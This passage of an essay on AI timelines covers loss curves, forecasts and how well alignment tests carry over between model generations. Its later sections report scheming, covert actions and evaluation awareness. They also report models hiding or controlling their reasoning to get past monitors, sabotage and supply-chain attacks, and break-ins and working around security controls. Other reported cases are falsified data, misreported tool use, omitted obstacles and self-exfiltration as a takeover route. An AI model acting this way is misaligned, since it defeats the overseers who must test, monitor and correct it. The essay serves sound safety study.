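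We also can't infer much about generations from a change of lead. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025 (Epoch's uncertainty range is 151.5 to 158.4), and GPT-5.2 scored 152 three weeks later (149.0 to 157.0). The ranges overlap, so GPT-5.2 might have been the better model. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra 176.4, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). But Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in the configuration available to the public.

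Some models that look separate on a chart may share most of their training. dprkay (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026) noticed that two unreleased Anthropic models in a METR chart had the same dates as public ones, and guessed that they were different saved versions of the same pretrained model. The unreleased models differed from the public ones by 1.6 to 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent rate.

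### How perplexity works

OpenAI and Anthropic have published a measure that could distinguish new pretrained models from new versions of old ones. Jakub Pachocki gave OpenAI's figures in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with Anthropic's figures on 4 December.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To measure perplexity, researchers take text that they kept out of training, note the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and average the logarithms:

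L = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(token i, given the tokens before it)

Here n is the number of tokens and L is the loss, also called log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the power L. A perplexity of 2 means the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

GPT-4's loss on OpenAI's test data is about 0.91, and GPT-6.2 Astra's is 0.761. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability (a geometric mean) that the model gave to the right token rose from 40% to 47%. OpenAI measures loss on its own computer code, where many tokens are easy to predict, so much of the improvement probably came from the hard ones. To predict those, a model may have to work out what the program is meant to do.

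### OpenAI's curve

The table gives some of OpenAI's published losses, with scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index where Anthropic has reported them.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's data | Score on Anthropic's index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | not reported |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | not reported |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
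| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.732 | unknown |

The unusually large GPT-4.5 was the one exception to the plateau between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the loss figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Pachocki attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a lesser extent to AI systems helping with the research.

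There is no agreed definition of how much loss must fall to make a new generation. We could use the fall of 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, since most people would call those different generations. By that measure, OpenAI has advanced a little less than two generations from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, or slightly more than two if we include the internal model. Nearly all of the advance came in 2026. At the 2026 rate, OpenAI would produce a new generation every six months.

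Pachocki expects abilities that he cannot name to appear at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. OpenAI's internal model was at 0.732 in November. At that rate of 0.156 a year, OpenAI's models would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four, which means early 2027. At the 2022 to 2025 rate, reaching that range would take between one and a half and two and a half years.

Loss cannot keep falling at the 2026 rate for long. It would reach zero in under five years, and a model with zero loss would have to predict every token with certainty. The minimum is above zero because some of what people write is unpredictable, but OpenAI does not know how far above. Loss will fall more slowly as models approach the minimum, and Pachocki expects each small gain to bring a larger increase in intelligence, so a fall of 0.08 may increase intelligence much more in 2027 than it did in 2023.

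### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan's figures use different data and units, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. Claude 1 had a loss of 0.313 in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus had 0.295 a year later. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, released between June 2024 and February 2025, all had about 0.279. Mythos Preview reached 0.250 in April 2026, and Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 stayed close to it. Opus 5.5 had 0.243 and Fable 5.2 had 0.237.

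If we count the fall from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.016) as one generation, Anthropic's released models have advanced nearly five generations since Claude 1, or between five and six counting its latest internal model. That is about one generation every eight months, compared with one every twenty months for OpenAI over the same period. This difference depends on which pair of models we use to define a generation for each company, so it doesn't show that Anthropic moves faster. Both curves show that several numbered releases can share one level of pretraining, and that pretraining improved much faster in 2026 than in the previous two years.

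Kaplan also disclosed three models that Anthropic had not released. In August 2026 the company already had an internal model with a loss of 0.238, almost the same as Fable 5.2's, which was released in November. By November, its best internal model had a loss of 0.225 and scored 186.3 on Anthropic's index, 6.9 points above Fable 5.2. That gap is larger than the 4.7 points between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

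AI companies use new models internally before they sell them, and a misaligned model could do harm at that stage. A count of public releases therefore lags behind the models already in use. At Anthropic the lag seems to be about three months, which is a large part of the time left on the shortest forecasts.

### What loss leaves out

Pretraining loss does not reflect anything developers do to a model after pretraining. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had nearly the same loss, but their scores on Anthropic's index rose from 127 to 149. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points lower. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he thinks it tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, not an upper one (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's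 Loss Curve*). This is one of his reasons for opposing industry limits based on loss alone.

This omission is serious for alignment researchers. A model that reasons at length before answering can plan and notice that it is being tested in ways its predecessor could not, yet both would count as the same generation on the loss curve if they started from equally good pretrained models.

Training compute is no better a marker of a new generation. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, says that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, and many took far fewer. Much of the improvement in models now comes from better methods, so a model can be a generation ahead without being larger.

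Mowshowitz also reports a concern about the measurement itself. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for the change. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so each token tends to cover more text and be harder to predict. Without a correction, the early part of the curve would be too flat, understating how much OpenAI's models improved between 2023 and 2025. This would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

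OpenAI concedes that it has little held-out data, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but does not rule it out. He also questions how much of the recent progress in mathematics came from lower loss. Pachocki reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to solve open problems one after another. But everything about the models was improving at the same time, so this is weak evidence that lower loss was the cause.

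Microsoft provided a partial check by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data with the same tokenizer. It got 0.819, close to the value for the pretrained model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. A second company can evidently reach similar values, but this doesn't show what those values mean for a model's abilities.

Capability scores have sped up far less in 2026 than the fall in loss has. METR made this comparison too, and 凤凰网 reports METR's range for the acceleration in loss as about four to ten times. Either the capability index misses much of what the new models can do, or a fall in loss brings less ability than it seems to. The first explanation fits the difficulty that METR's own testers report in the title of their latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

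OpenAI seems to have gone through about three generations since GPT-4. The first was the move to reasoning models in late 2024, which does not show up in loss, and the other two were improvements in pretraining in 2026. Three generations in 44 months is about one every 15 months, near the fast end of the range estimated from flagship releases. This figure is rough, and counting the move from chat to agents as another generation would shorten the interval.

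### What forecasters expect, and when

OpenAI has the most specific near-term date, though it is a company's goal rather than a neutral forecast. Sam Altman, its chief executive, set a target of building a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Pachocki, the chief scientist, considers it conceivable that AI could produce a sudden run of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, but he does not give a probability.

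Anthropic predicted AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expects this to have proved clearly wrong by mid-2027. It still predicts rapid progress, with AI by early 2027 succeeding more often than not at tasks that would take a skilled research engineer a full day, and perhaps doubling the speed of research engineering at frontier companies.

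In 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027*. In it, AI systems can by now complete software tasks that would take a person months, and by the end of 2027 they can complete ones that would take more than a year. The group has since revised its forecasts.

In late July 2026, Metaculus, a website that pools predictions from the public, forecast a "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. The weakly general AI has to pass fairly modest tests, including a university entrance exam and a video game, while the general system has to do much more, including assembling a model car with a robot. About 1,800 people contributed to the first forecast and about 1,900 to the second.

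The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median forecast for its arrival was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction. The institute's definition is demanding, requiring AI to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute has also said that, judging by recent test results, the median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress.

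Much of the spread comes from differences in these definitions. An AI system could do all the work of an AI researcher and still be worse than most lawyers at law, so someone could expect the automated researcher in 2028 and the institute's version of general intelligence in the 2040s without contradiction.

None of these events is the same as reaching critical capabilities. A system could do irreversible harm without being able to assemble a model car or excel in every profession. It may only need to be very good at hacking, persuasion and planning, and to face weak defences. An automated AI researcher might at first be unable to overpower anyone, but it could shorten the time until another system can. Christiano's estimate of takeover risk is for an event closer to reaching critical capabilities.

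### Could the short forecasts be too short?

Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasters have relied on tests much tidier than real work. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. At an 80% success rate, Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks of about four hours in early 2026, and forecasters who extend the trend get far longer tasks for the newest models. But in records of real research tasks, models succeeded 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam's adjustment for faulty tools and unclear instructions, and about 9 minutes at Google. By his reckoning, the forecasters' estimates are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

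Whether the gap is growing matters more than its size. A factor of 33 is about five doublings. If the length of real tasks doubled every four months, the rate recent estimates give for the benchmark, models would close the gap in about 20 months, and a forecast of 2028 would move to late 2029 or 2030. Naam's more important claim is that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly than this between June and October 2026. If that continues, the short forecasts could be wrong by many years.

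Five months of records from one company cannot settle the question. Researchers may also give models harder work as the models improve, which would lower the success rate on tasks of a given length even as ability rose. Still, Naam's data, unlike the test scores, come from the kind of work the forecasts are about, so they are a good reason to take the longer timelines in the next table seriously.

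### The count

The table counts whole intervals from December 2026. It treats each flagship model as one generation and uses OpenAI's two most recent gaps.

| Time left | What the date corresponds to | Releases, one every 2 months | Generations, one every 13 months | Generations, one every 29 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| About 15 months | OpenAI's target for an automated researcher | 7 | 1 | 0 |
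| 3 years | Christiano's period of high risk | 18 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 years | Four years after Metaculus's date for general AI | 60 | 9 | 4 |
| Over 20 years | The Forecasting Research Institute's medians | 120 or more | 18 or more | 8 or more |

Three months of the current interval have already passed. Counting from the release of GPT-6 Astra instead would raise the three-year count at 13-month intervals from two generations to three. The other counts would not change.

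Researchers can learn more by studying models from several companies, but three companies don't provide three times as many generations. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI build models of similar ability at about the same time. A remedy that works on all three companies' models has been tested more broadly than one that works on a single company's model, but it hasn't been tested on a more capable generation.

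The table also assumes that critical capabilities arrive on a fixed date, whatever developers do. They are more likely to arrive when models reach a certain level of ability, so the number of generations left depends on how far away that level is. Suppose it is two generations beyond today's best models. If development runs twice as fast, researchers still see two generations but have half as long to study each one. With 13 months between generations and four months per research cycle, they can complete three cycles on each generation. At the six-month pace of OpenAI's recent loss curve, they can complete only one.

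A pause adds research time but no model generations. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks before pretraining its next model adds about a third of a research cycle. To get more generations before AI reaches a given level of ability, developers would have to take smaller steps between models, for example by training and studying an intermediate model they would otherwise have skipped.

### Have models already passed a critical threshold?

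OpenAI has already rated some of its models "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. GPT-6 Astra was the first to receive the rating, on 1 September 2026, and both GPT-6.2 models have it too. In the framework's April 2025 version, a model qualifies if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help.

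The rating covers only cybersecurity, so it doesn't show that there are no generations left before critical capabilities. OpenAI also released these models with safeguards that restrict their use for advanced hacking. People can recover from most cyberattacks by repairing the software, restoring the data and cutting off the attacker. To cause a takeover, a misaligned system would have to keep control while people tried to take it back, which probably requires more than hacking skill.

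The distinction has exceptions. Some results of a cyberattack are permanent, such as deaths in a hospital whose systems have failed. Nobody can recall a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, once they have been copied to computers the developer cannot find. If a model could copy itself to outside computers and keep running there, people could no longer switch it off. Hacking ability is a large part of what a model would need to do this.

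OpenAI's cybersecurity ratings also give reason to doubt that dangerous thresholds will fall neatly between generations. OpenAI first treated a model as "High", the level below "Critical", when it released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. GPT-6 Astra reached "Critical" seven months later, about half the time between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had preliminary evidence on 7 August that the model might be "Critical", and moved it into more secure environments. It began releasing the model on 3 September, less than four weeks after this first evidence.

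GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement. Self-improvement may not advance at the same speed as cybersecurity, but if it did, a model would reach the "Critical" level in about June 2027, before the next flagship is due at the 13-month pace.

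## How much does one model generation teach about the next?

Researchers can forecast fairly well how often a new model will show familiar faults in ordinary use, as long as it resembles the last model and people use it the same way. They have been much worse at predicting whether their tests and monitoring will still work on it. For example, GPT-6 Astra misbehaved less than its predecessor in most of OpenAI's tests, but its written reasoning revealed less about what it was doing, and in several tests it more often detected that it was being tested.

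### Training models not to scheme

In 2025 OpenAI worked with Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, on training models not to scheme. A model schemes if it pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing some other goal. The researchers counted covert actions as a stand-in for scheming. A covert action is one in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports covert actions in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

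The researchers trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about a short set of written principles before acting, because penalising covert actions directly might only have taught the models to hide them better. The principles prohibited covert actions and strategic deception, and required the models to report violations and to refuse openly if they could not comply.

They then ran 26 evaluations with more than 180 simulated environments. Different researchers had built these independently so that they would not resemble the training. Covert actions fell about thirtyfold, from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. The remedy carried over to unfamiliar situations, but rare, serious failures remained.

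The improvement was much smaller in conversations that resembled real use of ChatGPT. The rate of ordinary deception, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task, fell from 31.4% to 14.2%. The researchers measured this rate by a different method, so the two results are not directly comparable, and OpenAI said it did not fully understand why they differed.

One possible reason is evaluation awareness. Covert actions increased when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from a model's written reasoning, and decreased when they inserted such remarks. The models had also become more aware of tests after the anti-scheming training, so part of the thirtyfold fall may have come from recognising the tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning, meant only to make models more capable, raised awareness too. OpenAI predicted that later models would be even more aware if training methods stayed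 the same.

### How evaluation awareness weakens later evidence

That prediction has mostly held. Apollo found that GPT-5.5 mentioned being tested in 27.7% of samples and GPT-6 Astra in 41.1% at the same reasoning effort, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models in several openly available families were better at detecting tests. One exception is that reasoning about graders became more common as training went on in the o3 line of models but was no more common in GPT-5.5, according to *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026).

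A simple model shows how rising awareness distorts a comparison between generations:

measured rate = a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₂

Here a is the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, r₁ is how often it misbehaves in those runs, and r₂ is how often it misbehaves in the others. Suppose two models never misbehave when they recognise a test and misbehave 10% of the time otherwise. With Apollo's two awareness rates, the older model would score 7.2% and the newer one 5.9%. The newer model would appear to misbehave almost a fifth less often, but people using it would notice no difference.

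Awareness at these rates could not explain a thirtyfold fall, which would require the model to recognise about 97% of the tests. But models may recognise more tests than they mention. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier could use a model's internal activity to tell test prompts from real ones. This worked for all six models studied, though far from perfectly for some. The result does not show that the models acted on this information.

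Researchers also disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they remarked on being tested. This conflicts with OpenAI's editing experiment. The effect may differ between models, which would be a reason not to assume that a result carries over from one model to the next.

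The problem can grow with each research cycle because developers keep the remedies that lower the measured rate. A remedy can do this by improving the model's behaviour everywhere or by making the model better at spotting tests, and the score looks the same either way. After several cycles, developers may have unintentionally selected for models that spot tests.

When Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra on a simulated research task, the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done so in 36 of 100, a rate about 200 times higher. Apollo nevertheless said that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model so often mentioned being tested and because Apollo had only three days for testing. Earlier in 2026, Apollo had declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a similar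 reason.

### Forecasting misbehaviour from real conversations

Developers can avoid many of the clues that reveal a test by using real conversations between people and an earlier model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried this at OpenAI. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. They used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave in real use, then compared the forecast with its behaviour after release.

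The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the real rates, though they had updated the simulation method after the model came out. They compared the simulation with one of OpenAI's standard tests, a set of prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Where both methods applied and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the standard test. Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

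This is the best evidence so far that alignment researchers can make a forecast and then check it. But a high correlation is easier to get when some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others. Overall, the simulation did about as well as assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the model before it. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and for 8 of the 11 kinds whose rates changed most. Much of its accuracy came from the models being alike. OpenAI's loss curve was nearly flat up to GPT-5.2, so the study mostly tested whether findings carry over between releases, which is an easier test than whether they carry over between generations.

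The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and behaves as if it had run a search. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They traced most of the error to differences between the simulated and real software. Without those differences, their largest error for any kind of misbehaviour would have been about 2.5-fold. Calculator hacking had first appeared in GPT-5.1, and a later test showed that the researchers' automated search of simulated conversations would have found it before that model's release.

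The simulation also looked much less like a test than traditional evaluations did. When asked to sort transcripts, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and a similar share of simulated ones.

OpenAI later used the method on a larger step, from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. It ran both models on 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking or working around security controls, in 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's. Astra mentioned being tested in 9.6% of the tasks and Sol in 2.8%, so the simulation had become easier to recognise. But Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags when every task in which either model mentioned being tested was excluded, which suggests that stated awareness of being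 tested did not cause the improvement.

### GPT-6 Astra behaved better but was harder to monitor

OpenAI built some of its tests for Astra only after training the model, to see whether good behaviour carried over to new situations. In one test, the models ran into barriers such as a denied login. Astra looked for a way around them in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. In another, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking problems and planted an easier target outside the assigned task. Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI designed this second test after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, and says it did not train Astra on similar traps.

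The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied a similar question and got the opposite result. It gave models difficult hacking exercises in a simulated network that seemed to have internet access, and watched for supply-chain attacks, which were outside the exercise. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker slips malicious code into software that the target relies on. Astra completed one in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none of a smaller set of runs, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* (2026).

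Part of the increase may reflect Astra's greater skill, because a weaker model could attempt such an attack and fail to complete it. Astra also often considered that the environment might be simulated, so it might have been more careful on a real network. Clear instructions made attacks much rarer. In figures OpenAI published earlier, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when nobody had said whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when the instructions excluded it more explicitly. Still, anyone who had seen only OpenAI's planted-target test would have predicted a change in the wrong direction on AISI's test.

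Researchers also monitor models by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers or acts. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), researchers from several organisations called this method promising but possibly fragile. In March 2026, OpenAI and three universities published more reassuring evidence that models have little control over their reasoning, which will make it hard for them to hide a plan in it. They told models to alter their reasoning, for example by avoiding a certain word, and most of the models they tested succeeded less than 10% of the time. GPT-5.4 managed it for only 0.3% of long passages. Reinforcement learning seemed to help, because it reduced this control more than tenfold, according to The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*.

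Six months later, neither finding held for Astra. In passages of similar length, GPT-5.5 controlled its reasoning 1.7% of the time, Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. Reinforcement learning now increased control instead of reducing it. In one example, OpenAI asked Astra for the name of an official and told it to think about anything except the question. In its reasoning, Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk, and then it gave the right answer. OpenAI does not know the cause, but is fairly confident that it had not directly rewarded or penalised the reasoning to any significant extent.

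| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacked the planted target (OpenAI) | not given | 55.4% | 0% |
| Completed a supply-chain attack (AISI) | 0% | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Controlled its written reasoning (OpenAI) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Mentioned being tested (Apollo) | 27.7% | not measured | 41.1% |

Astra was also harder to monitor when nobody asked it to hide anything. It wrote less reasoning, sometimes none, and often left out the evidence that a monitor needed. Most of this gap closed when Astra wrote more. When OpenAI told it to secretly sabotage a simulation of the company's own systems, it often got past monitors given only its reasoning, but a sensitive monitor that was also given its actions caught nearly every attempt. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text.

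OpenAI released Astra partly because it behaved better than Sol in tests. But the company judged misbehaviour in the Codex simulation by reading the models' reasoning, and Astra's reasoning reveals less. If this method caught only half as large a share of Astra's serious misbehaviour as of Sol's, the two models would have misbehaved about equally often. Nothing published shows so large a drop, and many serious actions are visible without the reasoning. Even so, the two counts are not directly comparable, because Astra's reasoning provided less evidence of misbehaviour.

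The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its answer. This stage made reasoning easier to monitor in three models that researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor. Nobody has shown that it would do the same for a model like Astra.

GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, scored much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. But it was more likely to omit known obstacles from its reports, showed more signs of evaluation awareness, and was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Mowshowitz reads the similar scores as a sign of losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve.

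### What changes between generations

A new training method can reverse an earlier finding, as reinforcement learning did for control over reasoning. This is a particular problem when researchers know that something happens but not why. The March study correctly measured the effect of reinforcement learning on the models of the time, but without an explanation for it, researchers could not predict when the effect would stop.

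Longer tasks give a model more chances to go wrong. If it oversteps its instructions in one action out of 1,000, independently each time, a 10-action task goes wrong about 1% of the time and a 500-action task about 39% of the time. A developer who tested only short tasks could correctly report a low failure rate, yet badly misjudge how often the next model will fail on the longer tasks people give it. Long tasks can also put a model in situations that short ones never do, such as failing repeatedly at a problem that may be impossible.

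New tools make new faults possible. For example, a model can misuse a browser as a calculator only if it has a browser. Tools also make realistic testing harder, because the effect of an action depends on files, accounts and websites that testers have to reconstruct. If they let an unreleased model act on the real ones, it could cause the harm they want to predict.

Tests of a single agent can also miss what happens when many agents run at once. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI examined a sample of Sol's reasoning on similar problems and found that 43% of the runs included speculation about other agents or contacting them, compared with under 4% for Astra. OpenAI also built a test with a simulated message board carrying improper instructions. Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none. These tests do not cover messages between agents working for the same user in the same program,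 which OpenAI has already noticed internally.

### How much can clean runs prove?

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p on every run, and that the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n. Because the bound is one-sided, it is slightly lower than the upper limits of the two-sided intervals given earlier for the same number of runs.

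| Trials without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 54,218 | about 1 in 18,000 |
| 1,000,000 | about 3 in 1,000,000 |

If each model generation counts as one trial, the evidence will always be weak. Three safe generations in a row would be compatible with a 63% chance that the next one fails. Supporters of iteration can reply that each use of a model should count as a trial, because any use could reveal misalignment. People use these models millions of times a day, so by that count developers would already have far more trials than any bridge builder ever had.

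The reply works for faults that appear at random in ordinary use, and the forecasts by Williams and colleagues show how useful such data can be. It works less well for a fault that every run shares. All copies of a model have the same weights, so a million runs still test only one design. De Havilland's test had the same weakness, because it pressurised a single piece of fuselage 16,000 times.

The bound also assumes that the next trial is like the previous ones. Suppose an evaluator begins with a 10% probability that a model behaves well only until it has a real chance to escape human control. If no test offers such a chance, or if the model recognises every test that seems to, it would produce the same clean record as a fully aligned model, so the evaluator's estimate should still be 10% after a million clean runs.

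Partial recognition has a milder effect. If a model recognises 99% of tests and behaves well in all of those, only 100 of 10,000 clean runs are evidence of how it acts when it thinks nobody is testing it. The upper bound on its rate of bad behaviour in that situation is about 3%, a hundred times higher than if all 10,000 runs counted. This example is deliberately harsh. GPT-5.2 identified about that share of traditional tests when asked directly, but it mentioned being tested far less often while doing them.

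Very rare failures are hard to detect even when every test run counts as evidence. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has only about a 10% chance of containing one. Testers would need about 30 million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing it. They can test more heavily in situations where they expect trouble, but only if they know which situations those are.

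Testing models from several companies helps a little, because the models do not share weights. The covert actions seen in 2025 were stronger evidence of a general problem because they appeared in models from three developers. But those developers use similar data and methods, so their models may still share a flaw.

### Why is loss easier to forecast than conduct?

Developers can predict one property of a new model much more precisely. If they train larger and larger models by the same method, pretraining loss tends to follow a smooth curve:

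L(C) = a × C^(−b) + c

C is the computing power used in training, c is the lowest loss the method could reach, and a and b are positive constants that researchers fit to smaller models. OpenAI used this formula to predict GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computing power.

Such forecasts also depend on the method staying the same. OpenAI's loss began to fall about seven times as fast in early 2026, and nobody could have predicted that from the earlier trend. Within one method, loss is easy to forecast because it is an average over a huge number of tokens. Serious misbehaviour is harder to forecast because it may occur in one task in a thousand, or even less often, and a small model may never show it because it lacks the skill.

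Developers also shape a model's behavior largely after pretraining, in ways that loss does not reflect. Researchers measure loss on a fixed set of text, but behavior depends on the situations people put the model in. Two models could therefore predict that text equally well and still act differently when, for example, a login fails.

Loss is partly linked to safety. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models with lower pretraining loss can do more without writing down their reasoning. OpenAI's researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they improve. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), the blogger draganover wants every frontier developer to publish this relationship. A developer who can forecast loss could then estimate how much the next model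 will be able to do without writing down its reasoning. The estimate would not show whether the model would use that ability to do harm.

Researchers have also looked for similar curves for oversight, in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) models this as a contest and rates both sides with Elo scores, as in chess. On the usual scale, a player rated 400 points higher has an expected score of about 91%. When the stronger system led by 400 points in general ability, the chance of successful oversight was 51.7% in a debating game, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10.0% in a search for hidden flaws in code and 9.4% in a war game. The chances fell further when the overseen system was stronger. To apply these curves to a real model, a developer would have to know which game its oversight most resembles, since the choice of game could change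 the chance of success by a factor of five.

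## Can automated experiments make up for the shortage of time?

AI agents can now run some alignment experiments much faster and more cheaply than people can. Automation gives researchers more research cycles before AI reaches critical capabilities only if it speeds up alignment research more than capabilities research, and nobody has yet shown that it does. Faster experiments also do not produce new generations of models to check the results on.

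### An automated experiment, step by step

In automated alignment research, AI systems propose, run and judge the experiments. Chen and colleagues built such a system from agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and published the results in August 2026. They gave the agents ten known alignment failures to reduce, each in a small, openly available model.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Model the agents trained |
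| --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's belief instead of holding to the truth | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request in disguise | Phi-4-mini |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Power seeking | Acts covertly or harmfully to gain a needless advantage | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Deception | Under pressure, states what it privately treats as false | Gemma-2-2B |
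| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | Llama-3.2-3B |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | Olmo-3-7B |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it should not | Phi-4-mini |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | Qwen3.5-2B |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | Olmo-3-7B |

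Four other agents first searched the published literature and wrote up each method they found as a short recipe. Five research agents then worked on each failure in parallel, repeating the same loop:

1. The agent reads the recipes and the scores of earlier methods, chooses an idea and writes a short paper about it. The system locks the paper before any results exist, so the agent cannot invent a rationale afterwards.
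2. One AI monitor reads the code and rejects any method that uses test data or copies answers from a stronger model. Another checks that the code does what the paper describes.
3. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip.
4. A separate program scores the result on three to five safety benchmarks and on tests of general ability. The agent never sees the test questions.
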